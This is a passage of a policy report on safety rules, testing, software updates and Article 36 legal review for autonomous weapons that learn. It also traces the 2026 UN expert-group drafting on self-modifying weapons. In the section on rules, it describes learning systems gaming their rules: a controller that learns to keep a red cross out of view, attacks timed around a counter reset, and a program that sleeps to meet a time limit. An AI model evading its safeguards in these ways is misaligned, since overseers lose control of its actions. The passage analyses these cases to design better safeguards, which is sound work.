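The margin also has to make attacks less likely, so a rule that permits attacks must be narrow, even though a rule against them can safely be broad. The Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

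### Is there always a safe action left?

A layer that blocks unsafe actions needs other actions to replace them. Miller and colleagues show that inertia and delay can leave a backup controller unable to prevent an accident. Rules can also combine to prohibit every option.

Scarbro and colleagues point out that designers of shields must choose between a relative and a fixed limit on risk. A relative limit compares each action with the safest one available, so it always permits something. If the only options carry a 30% and a 35% risk of disaster, a shield with a relative limit may permit the 30% option, while one with a fixed limit of 10% would block both, leaving the system stuck. Only the fixed limit supports an overall guarantee, and that guarantee assumes the system never gets stuck. The team suggests handing control to a person when it does, and treating the event as a warning. Designers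 can also make the shield look further ahead.

When rules about attacking conflict, the natural solution is to hold fire, which a weapon can nearly always do. If an order to attack convoys conflicts with a ban on hitting a hospital, Arkin's ethical governor gives priority to the ban. Conflicts between rules about movement are harder to resolve. For example, one rule might make a drone return to base when it has fuel for 25 km, while another forbids it from crossing a town. If the direct route across the town is 20 km and the route around it is 30 km, the drone must break a rule or crash.

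Designers could raise the fuel threshold to 30 km plus a reserve, but that would shorten every mission. They could also rank the rules, but then the system would no longer be guaranteed to follow the lower-ranked one. Even stopping can be dangerous. Schraagen gives the example of self-driving cars that brake hard for pigeons and cause rear-end collisions.

### Can the learner alter or bypass the rule?

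To stop a learning system from editing its own rules, engineers prefer to run the safety layer on separate hardware, with its own power supply and memory that the learned software cannot write to. This adds weight, cost and another part that can fail.

A learning system can sometimes get around a rule even when the rule runs on separate hardware. Suppose a weapon aborts whenever its camera detects a red cross, and the learned controller chooses the approach route. If completed attacks earn reward and aborted ones do not, the controller may learn to prefer routes that keep the symbol out of view. It can do this without any intention to deceive, just as Ofria's evolving programs had none when they passed the test that should have removed them. A separate camera would help, as would a rule requiring a clear view from several sides before an attack, but both would slow the weapon down and expose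 it for longer.

Outsiders can tamper with a weapon too. The philosopher Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, makes an argument with four steps:

1. A weapon that can apply the laws of war needs extremely complex software.
2. More complex software tends to have more bugs.
3. Bugs can give attackers a way in.
4. So the changes that make a weapon better at following the law also make it easier to hack.

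Klincewicz concludes that militaries should never deploy such weapons, because a hijacked one would do more harm than the soldiers' crimes that these weapons might prevent. Good evidence links complexity to bugs, and militants in Iraq recorded the camera feeds of US Predator drones. The comparison of harms is weaker, and Klincewicz admits it needs a more rigorous defence.

The argument is also a good reason to keep fixed rules small. A timer and a switch have far fewer places for a bug than a program that reasons about the law. If they are fully separate from the complex software, an attacker who takes over that software still cannot keep the weapon active after its time runs out. But until then, the attacker could do anything the rules permit.

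A more drastic fix is to cut the weapon's communications. Klincewicz accepts that this would make hijacking difficult, but says it would confine the weapon to stable, predictable places such as open desert or water. Nobody could recall it or correct its orders. Cutting every link may also be impractical, because a weapon that enforces a boundary usually needs satellite positioning, which depends on outside signals.

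### Does the rule say what its authors meant?

Learning systems are good at finding behaviour that satisfies the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. In one documented case, the GenProg program met its limit on processor time by sleeping forever.

Suppose a rule limits a weapon to two attacks an hour, and the counter resets on the hour. The weapon could attack at 10:58, 10:59, 11:00 and 11:01 without breaking the rule. Software that does not learn might do this occasionally by chance, but a system rewarded for rapid attacks could learn to do it regularly. Counting attacks over the previous 60 minutes would fix the problem, and is an easy change once somebody has noticed it.

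Colijn and Podar describe a hypothetical weapon that is given the task of reducing the sound of gunfire and starts attacking building sites and fireworks because they are loud. There appears to be no public record of a real weapon exploiting its rules in this way. The documented cases come from software and simulations, where researchers can watch thousands of attempts without anyone getting hurt.

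Developers can search for loopholes before approval by training a separate system to break the rules in a simulator. The search takes time and computing power, and finds only loopholes that exist in the simulator. Every exception they then add makes the rulebook longer, which makes bugs and conflicts more likely.

Rules can also be incomplete because nobody can list everything that matters. Klincewicz illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still working out irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

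Klincewicz argues that Arkin's governor has the same problem, because it has to identify which facts are relevant before it can apply the law to them. This objection is strong against a rule such as "cause no excessive harm" but much weaker against "stay inside this boundary", which the software can apply using only the drone's position and motion.

### Permitted steps that add up

A rule that checks each action separately can miss their combined effect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) against the broker Knight Capital describes the best-documented case, which comes from the stock market.

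Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones. An old version had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. In 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and a reused setting reactivated the old code there. With no working counter, the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

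Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Staff could see the position growing on a monitor, but the monitor did not show the limits and fell behind in heavy trading. Although Knight's software was not a learning system, a weapon's counter could fail in the same way. The counter has to sit between the software and the release mechanism, where it can block the next attack automatically.

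Small risks also add up over many steps. Scarbro and Mangal prove that their shield keeps a system safe for *H* steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^*H*, provided the true error rates are within the measured ranges. Here β is the minimum probability that a shield with perfect information would also allow an action that this shield permits, and γ is the minimum probability that such an action keeps the system safe. If both are 99.5%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. These are lower bounds, so the real probability may be much higher. Shorter missions each have a stronger guarantee, but the military then needs more of them.

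The same problem arises across machines. If each of 50 drones may make two attacks, the group may make 100. Commanders can set a limit for the whole group, but the drones need a reliable link to share the count. If they divide the total among the drones in advance, the drones need no link, but one may run out of attacks while another has some left.

Autonomous weapons on opposite sides could also escalate a conflict by responding to each other. If each side's weapons may answer an attack with up to 20% more force than they received, the force could grow to about six times the original after ten responses, even with both sides obeying the limit. No public case of this appears to exist. The nearest incidents may be those in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), which recounts that Patriots shot down two allied jets in 2003 and that a US jet fired on a Patriot radar unit.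 These were separate mistakes by people and machines on the same side, not an escalating exchange of fire.

A rule that pauses the weapon after a set number of responses and lets only a person restart it would break such a cycle. But it would leave the weapon's own side exposed during the pause, and the opponent might not have the same rule.

### Which rules are easiest to enforce?

Miller and colleagues say a safety layer can enforce limits such as staying out of a forbidden area and not running out of fuel. Sensors can measure both. The table ranks rules for a weapon from easiest to hardest to enforce, based on how much they depend on a recogniser or on judgement.

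| Rule | What the system needs | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off after a set time | A separate clock and switch | The learned software can reach them |
| Stop after a set number of attacks | A counter at the release mechanism | Several weapons each use their full allowance |
| Stay inside an area | Position, speed and a model of movement | A false position or a wrong model |
| Avoid listed places | Position and a current list | The list is out of date |
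| Avoid protected symbols, or attack only one type of vehicle | A recogniser's label | The recogniser drifts |
| Spare people who surrender or are not fighting | An interpretation of their conduct | The same behaviour can mean different things |
| Avoid excessive harm to civilians | A forecast of harm and a judgement of military value | No sensor can measure "excessive" |

The rules at the top do not determine whether a target is lawful, but they can reduce how often the weapon depends on the rules at the bottom. Suppose planners shrink the area in the earlier example so that the weapon encounters 100 objects instead of 1,000, and choose a location where only one of them is protected. The drifted recogniser then misses 0.2 protected objects on average instead of 4, and a limit of two attacks caps the damage if the recogniser is worse than expected. The drawbacks are that the weapon searches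 far fewer objects and that people have to know where the protected ones are before launch.

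## Should a weapon go on learning after it is fielded?

Learning in service can make a weapon's recogniser drift, which can weaken every rule that relies on its labels. That is a good reason to stop the learning once the weapon is fielded, but a frozen recogniser also becomes less accurate as enemies change how their vehicles look. An armed force can freeze the software, replace it through gated updates, or let it learn in the field, with or without limits on what it may learn.

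### What armed forces do now

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fielded weapon that learns while in use. The best evidence about current practice comes from Ukraine, where both sides use AI-guided drones, as Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Engineers revise the software often, but public accounts mostly describe them collecting combat data, retraining a model away from the front and issuing a new version.

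The most detailed account is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) by CSIS, a Washington think tank that interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian firms train small models for narrow tasks because these run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. They retrain them often because both armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

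The clearest timetable for updating a fielded system comes from Zvook, which is not a weapon but a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples to train the model, and then upgrades every station remotely.

Much of the training takes place in shared, secure centres. Ukrainian companies train and validate their algorithms in one called the "Dataroom", which Gosselin-Malo (2026) described in January in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. Britain gained access to another, Avengers AI Labs, in August, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British firms may train models there without taking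 the data away.

Central training rules out in situ learning for those models, but it does not prove that their updates are gated, meaning that people test and approve each version before installing it. There is much less public information about this testing and approval.

The CSIS report does not identify any drone that changed its own parameters in the field. Its statement that machine learning allows a system to "learn from each operation" is a general description of the technology, and CSIS adds that the drones then in use were limited to basic recognition and tracking.

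There are practical reasons why today's drones don't learn in the field. A one-way attack drone destroys itself, so anything it learned on board is lost unless it sent the data back first, and jamming often cuts the link. A training centre can combine footage from many flights and have people label it. These reasons are weaker for a reusable weapon with a powerful computer, such as a ship's gun, so the lack of field learning in today's drones is weak evidence about future weapons.

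### Claims about autonomy and performance

A drone that chooses its own targets does not necessarily learn, though the two abilities are easy to confuse in reports. In June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A year later, Ukraine's AI drones were attacking Russian supply lines in large numbers, as Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes. In a common arrangement, explained in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the drone locks on to a target and flies the last few hundred metres by itself. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person picked the target.

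Some drones may go further. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that two Russian models, the V2U and the Geran-4, select targets themselves. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) says that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation. But it also recounts a drone engineer's claim that ten Ukrainian quadcopters with no link to an operator killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, and it calls the engineer's statements the only evidence of such killings. Even if these reports are accurate, a frozen model could do everything they describe.

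Developers revise this software so often that a success rate means little without the version and date. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, but this estimate comes from interviews with people who make or use the drones, not from a controlled trial. A critic quoted by Euromaidan Press says that AI targeting often failed in unusual cases and that Russia did far better by steering drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Both could be right about different products at different times.

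### Why freeze a weapon, and why not

Freezing a weapon's software before it is fielded keeps the test results relevant, because the weapon runs the same software that people tested. It also keeps weapons of the same type alike, so engineers can reproduce a failure in one and correct it in all of them.

In evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute distinguished weapons that adapt from weapons that learn. A weapon that adapts may respond to bad weather or the presence of civilians in ways that people programmed in advance, so it remains fairly predictable. One that learns keeps changing its own parameters, which makes it less predictable, and Boulanin expected commanders to reject a weapon that might learn something unforeseen.

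Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the same committee that there was no clearly proven way to test non-deterministic systems, because the same test may give different results when repeated. That seems too pessimistic about systems that are random but unchanging. Enough repeated trials can measure their failure rate, just as enough rolls can show whether a die is loaded. Ovink's other concern, that the algorithm may change after deployment, is more serious.

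The case against freezing a weapon's learning once it is fielded is that opponents adapt. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario from a symposium held that May. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military targets. McKee and Colclough argue that soldiers may need to update such weapons within hours, not weeks or months.

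A weapon that overlooks a tank is mainly a military problem, but a frozen model can also become more dangerous to civilians. If the model has learned to associate anti-drone netting with tanks, and civilians then start putting nets on their vans, the weapon could mistake the vans for tanks, so refusing to update the model would not be the cautious choice.

In situ learning might not solve either problem. A weapon that fails to recognise a tank under tyres has no correct label to learn from, and if it trains on its own answer, it may become more confident that the object is harmless. A person who watches the footage can supply the label for developers to use in a gated update. The enemy's ability to adapt is therefore a strong argument for fast updates, but a much weaker one for weapons that update themselves.

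### What an update does to a test result

If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this is about 5%, and a higher failure rate makes a clean record even less likely. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of trials.

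An updated version has not been through any trials, so testers who want the same assurance have to start again. The table shows how much testing this would require if developers issued an update every week.

| Trials per version, all without failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 1,560 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 15,600 |
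| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 156,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,560,000 |

If a weapon fails once in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate rises to about 1 in 630. Testers who plan to tolerate one failure need about 4,740 trials, rather than 3,000, to support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Nobody has settled which row of the table is good enough. Bryan Jack, who advises the US Army on national security law, attended the same symposium and reports in the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* (2025) that none of the technical experts there would say what accuracy to expect from autonomous weapons, even in ten to fifteen years. They did discuss a "dial" that would let commanders choose between more false alarms and more missed targets. The dial would require more testing, because a weapon with five settings has five failure rates to measure, even if its model never changes.

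### Making repeat tests cheaper

The old version's record still has some value after an update. Testers can run both versions on the same recorded scenes and compare their decisions. If the versions decide differently in 30 of 3,000 scenes, people have to check only those 30, because in the other 2,970 the versions are either both right or both wrong.

If the new version is never wrong where the old one was right, testers can say with 95% confidence that the update introduces new errors in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 scenes. If they also have 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, they can say that the new one's is below about 2 in 1,000. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined claim is at least 90%. This is weaker evidence than a full retest would give, but testers can get it in an afternoon without live fire. The comparison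 needs scenes that resemble those the weapon will encounter, and it cannot show what would have happened next if the weapon had decided differently.

Developers must also keep these scenes out of the training data. CSIS reports that the Avengers team maintains a separate validation set for this purpose. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, for instance, the set includes pictures of the tank in other colours, hidden in bushes and covered with anti-drone nets.

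If developers keep submitting new versions, a bad one may eventually pass even a fresh test by chance. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If developers submit 20 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Testers should therefore record the rejected versions too, and require a longer test as the number of attempts grows.

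Staged release limits the harm from faults that testing misses. Suppose an update causes a wrong decision in 1% of missions. If an army installs it on 1,000 drones at once and each flies five missions before anyone notices, about 50 missions go wrong. If the army starts with 20 drones, they fly 100 missions and about one goes wrong. But there is a 37% chance that the fault does not appear in those 100 missions, and if it does, somebody still has to realise that the decision was wrong.

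A safer first stage is to let the new version record its decisions while the old one stays in control, as the Have Raider flight tests did with collision avoidance. This requires enough computing power to run both versions.

Rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version, is useful only if that version is still safe. It restores the old weakness along with the old test record, so the weapon would again fail to recognise tanks covered with tyres. Rollback can also increase the damage. During Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and the losses grew because the faulty old code then ran on those servers too. An army that releases updates in stages needs an accurate record of which version each weapon has, and it should test the rollback procedure before having to use it.

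Learning in the field makes all these methods much harder to use, because each new version replaces the old one before anyone can compare the two. If 100 weapons each updated themselves once an hour, they would produce 2,400 versions a day. Testing each version even 300 times would take 720,000 trials a day.

### When does a change need a new legal review?

After testing establishes how a weapon behaves, lawyers have to decide whether an armed force may use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews.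 The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough a review was.

Reviewers may approve a weapon for use only under certain conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions. If the vehicle went on learning, though, the checklist could become wrong without anyone noticing. Retraining might make the vehicle more accurate in rain and less accurate in bright sun, but commanders following the checklist would still wait for good weather to use it.

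Buchan also warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Enough trials can make luck an unlikely explanation within the tested conditions, but the warning is fair outside them, because testers who don't know why a recogniser works cannot tell when it will fail. Buchan says that if technical experts cannot show that a system is predictable enough, reviewers may have to limit it to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it if those limits are inadequate.

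A modified weapon can count as new, but in Buchan's view it needs another review only after a material change. Software that defends a state's computer network would need one if developers modified it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone would not need one if engineers made it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan concludes that states do not have to review AI weapons continuously. Australia's official guide, however, extends the review of autonomous weapons through their time in service.

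The US Army's threshold is similar to Buchan's. According to McKee and Colclough, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they modify a weapon in ways that substantially change its intended use or expected effects. They want the Army to define this threshold more strictly, and in particular to decide when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires another review.

A measured change in behaviour, such as any rise in the number of protected objects that the weapon labels as targets, would be a better trigger than the purpose of an update. For example, developers may retrain a recogniser only to detect tanks covered with tyres and find that it now also labels some tractors as tanks. This changes the weapon's effects on civilians, even though its intended use is the same.

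Small changes can also add up. If each of 50 updates alters 0.5% of a weapon's decisions, each may look immaterial, but together they could alter as many as 25%. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the last one they approved as well as with the previous one.

### Reviewing changes near the front

Under current Army policy, a central office conducts the legal reviews. McKee and Colclough call this a single point of failure that cannot keep up with the pace of change on a battlefield like Ukraine's. They propose three reforms:

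- Legal advisers in combat units could make a first review, with final approval from senior lawyers as the weapon matures.
- Regional commanders and their lawyers could approve some categories of change. In one version of this idea, the central office would review the basic weapon and the regional staff would review its modifications.
- A faster central board could set priorities, with AI software helping to identify the urgent cases.

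Buchan's analysis gives a reason for caution. He accepts that commanders can carry out reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will always have the technical knowledge they need or be able to reach people who have it. Their legal knowledge may also be too narrow, because a review has to cover all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

The second proposal handles this objection best. Specialists could review the basic weapon, decide which kinds of change regional staff may approve, and specify the tests each change must pass. A lawyer near the front would then have to check test results against a standard instead of working out from scratch how a neural network behaves.

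None of the reforms would shorten the tests. A lawyer who can approve a new version in an hour still needs evidence about it, and at such short notice that evidence will probably come from recorded scenes. The third proposal also needs a safeguard that limits the software to putting cases in order. A mistake in the order causes a delay, but if the software could decide that a change needs no review, a learned component would be controlling the check on other learned components.

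### Approving a range of behaviour in advance

Even a fast review may come too late for a weapon that learns in the field. Boulanin told the Lords committee that many people would consider such a weapon inherently unlawful, because each change would require another review. He thought it more likely that people would upload the data a weapon gathered on a mission, retest the system and then use it again, which is in effect a gated update.

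Many lawyers have suggested periodic reviews after the weapon enters service. But Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. If a weapon learns a new behaviour on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, it may have used force in an unreviewed way for four days.

In 2023, legal scholars argued that repeated field reviews can be lawful if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next one. Between reviews, the weapon must not be able to adopt any behaviour that the reviewers have not approved. Engineers would have to restrict its learning to ensure this, and restrict it more tightly when what the weapon might learn carries a greater legal risk.

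Suppose a gun learns how far ahead of a moving vehicle to aim. Reviewers approve any correction within 2 metres of the original setting, and the software can change the correction by at most 10 centimetres a day. The correction will stay within the approved limits for at least 20 days, so the next review has to take place by then. A fixed rule that stopped the correction at 2 metres would remove the deadline, provided that testers had tried the whole range of corrections.

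The scholars distinguish optimising a behaviour from adopting a new one. Learning to aim better at a moving target is optimisation, and needs no further review unless it increases the risk of unlawful harm. If the gun learned to fire at targets closer to civilians than the reviewers had assumed, it would need a new review, even if this made it more likely to hit. The distinction is useful but not always easy to apply, because aiming further ahead also changes where missed shots land, and reviewers would need to consider who might be standing there.

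This approach suits aiming because a correction in metres has a clear physical meaning, which a change to an image recogniser's parameters lacks. Engineers can limit how far those parameters move, but the distance may not indicate how much the recogniser's behaviour changes. Even a small movement may change how it labels an ambulance. SafeAdapt, which keeps a controller's parameters inside a certified region, has worked in small grid worlds, but nobody appears to have shown the same for a battlefield recogniser.

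Reviews in the field would also be hard to organise. Reviewers would need access to weapons in a combat zone, and each weapon might have learned something different. Software in the weapon could report changes and trigger a review, but it would have to detect which changes matter legally. A fixed limit on learning is more dependable because it still works when nobody can reach the weapon.

### How civil aviation treats learning software

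Aviation regulators have faced the same choice and so far have mostly worked with frozen models. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union's aviation safety agency excluded learning in operation from its 2024 guidance.

One reason is that testing alone cannot establish the level of safety aviation requires. For large airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb above, testers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to support that figure. That would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. Regulators therefore also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, and this evidence too applies to a particular version.

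The comparison with aviation favours frozen models and gated updates, but armies have less time. Civil autopilots don't face an enemy who keeps changing the environment to confuse them, and an airline can ground an aircraft until regulators approve a correction. An army under attack may have to choose between an outdated weapon and a hastily tested one. It can still copy aviation's practice of approving specific versions, even if it accepts a higher failure rate. Fast updates are also less risky when the weapon has independent protections like those on the X-62A.

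### What people can promise under each option

| Option | What people can promise | What they cannot promise | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The tested failure rate, while conditions match the test | Good performance against new vehicles, camouflage or decoys | Before use, and again if the intended use or the law changes |
| Gated updates | A known version on each date, with its own test record | Protection from new tactics before the next update | Before use and after each material change |
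| Learning within approved bounds | Behaviour inside the range that people tested, if a fixed rule enforces it | Which behaviour in that range the weapon will use | One review of the whole range, repeated before the weapon could leave it |
| Unrestricted learning | Only limits enforced outside the learned software, such as time and area | Any failure rate for the version now running | Out of date after the first change that matters |

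An armed force can choose different options for different parts of a weapon. Gated updates suit the recogniser, because its errors can kill civilians and nobody can describe its safe range in a few numbers. Aiming and navigation corrections could change within approved bounds, since engineers can measure them and stop them at a limit. Freezing every other learned component during a mission would let the commander know which version is running.

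Unrestricted learning in a recogniser is very hard to reconcile with Article 36, because reviewers would be approving behaviour that nobody can describe. The strongest case for it is a long mission without communications against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, but the weapon would then have no reliable labels to learn from, and nobody could correct anything it learned wrongly. Using a frozen model on shorter missions and updating it between them would sacrifice some performance but let people check what had changed before the next launch.

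## What have states agreed about weapons that modify themselves?

States conduct their own legal reviews and usually keep them secret, so other states find out little about a weapon that learns. A shared rule could do more, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have long discussed one. But they decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. In September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. One element concerns weapons that change their own mission parameters, the limits people set for one use of a weapon. This element is not binding, and it covers less than it first appears to.

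### China's "evolution" test

China raised the subject early, in an April 2018 working paper that gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics. The first four are that the weapons carry enough force to kill, no human controls them at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, and they kill regardless of circumstances or target. The fifth is "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

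Critics object that almost no real weapon has all five characteristics in China's definition. A loitering munition that finds its own targets with a frozen recogniser does not evolve, and neither does a ship's automatic gun, which can also be switched off. An army could field thousands of drones that choose their own targets without any of them meeting the definition. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Lundgren and Wood similarly object to any definition that requires a weapon to rewrite its own program.

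"Evolution" is also hard to test for, because testers can't list functions that nobody expects. A developer might even avoid meeting the criterion by warning in the manual that the weapon could learn to attack new types of target, since people would then expect the change. China did, however, single out the kind of weapon that is hardest to test. In 2022 it used the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and left room for "acceptable" ones that people can control and switch off.

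The 2026 elements define these weapons without mentioning learning. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without a human operating it. A frozen weapon can therefore qualify. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records that China welcomed the report's adoption. That does not necessarily mean China has given up its own definition, because paragraph 25 leaves states free to reach a different understanding later.

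The new definition also raises a question about changes that don't involve learning. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, different parts may identify, check and attack a target depending on the circumstances. A weapon could start behaving differently because a new sensor was feeding it data.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

In 2021 the ICRC called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The cause of the unpredictability does not matter under this test, so a simple mine could fail it, while a gun that learns to adjust its aim within tested limits could pass. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a similar demand in November 2026.

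This is a better test than China's because it is based on what a commander needs to know. Its weakness is the word "sufficiently". Delegates in Geneva had the same difficulty with a separate requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. The December 2025 draft left out earlier language on predictability, some participants asked for it to be restored at a consultation in January, and the July draft included it. In September, Australia and Singapore wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United Kingdom also wanted a qualifier, and observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

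A qualifier is reasonable because no weapon is perfectly predictable. But one state might accept one wrong decision in a hundred uses and another only one in ten thousand, and both could call their weapons adequately predictable. When the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report, he described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. His summary did not mention predictability, so it doesn't show whether the report kept the word.

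The ICRC also asked in August for two rules that would reduce the damage a changing weapon could do. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict such weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank's status does not change in that way, so a weapon limited to tanks depends less on up-to-date information, though it still needs a recogniser that can identify tanks.

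### One clause through the drafts

The GGE on LAWS addressed self-modification most directly in one clause of its December 2025 draft, which said states "should" ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The draft gave real-time machine learning as one way a system might modify them. It did not define mission parameters, but the preceding measure listed limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.

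Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for one hour. It finds nothing, calculates that the enemy has probably moved, and extends its search to the next valley. The clause is aimed at this kind of decision. The commander judged the risk to civilians in the first valley and may know nothing about the second.

The Chair discussed the draft on 28 January 2026 with observers, including non-member states, international organisations and campaigners. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some of them objected to the word "significantly". The objection has force because a clause that prohibits only significant changes lets a weapon make insignificant ones by itself, and somebody has to decide in advance where the line falls. A few participants also wanted the text to require new training and technical support for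 users when AI systems change, because developers update such systems continuously. Others complained that the draft recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them.

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) describes the March session, where delegates returned to the draft. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July, a further revision of 3 September and the final report. By July, the measures on human judgement and control were in paragraph 36, and the ICRC urged states to keep the level of detail in sub-paragraphs (a) to (d).

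The argument about "significantly" continued in September over a related clause, on when states should review a modified weapon. The draft then referred to changes with a "substantial" impact, and Mexico and Belgium were uneasy about the word. Mozambique and the United Kingdom preferred "material", and the United Kingdom said that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with that standard. Ukraine, whose companies constantly retrain their drone software, opposed proposals to merge the clause with the one on new weapons and called the modification clause an important safeguard.

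On 3 September the Chair told delegates that the revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair was discussing paragraph 37(d), apparently the mission-parameters clause before a final renumbering. The GGE adopted its report late on 4 September, with the clause as paragraph 36(d).

Paragraph 36(d) most likely means that a weapon should not materially modify its mission parameters without human intervention. None of these accounts quotes the paragraph as adopted, so this reading relies on the Chair's description of the previous day's draft and on a statement by Türkiye. Some details are uncertain, including whether the adopted text still refers to machine learning.

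"Material" would be a modest improvement on "significantly". In ordinary legal use, even a small change is material if it could affect a decision. Suppose a drone moves the edge of its search area by 200 metres. In an empty desert, this probably makes no difference. In a town, the extra strip might contain a hospital, and a commander who knew that might not have launched the drone, so the change would be material. The drone cannot reliably identify which changes are material, because that depends on what the commander would have cared about. The safest way to comply is to prevent it from changing the boundary at all.

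Small changes can add up, so after each one, engineers should compare the system's limits with those a person last approved. A drone that enlarged its operating area by 1% an hour would enlarge it by about 61% in two days.

### Türkiye's reading

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) to still allow "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", such as self-protection and navigation. This account comes from a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software.

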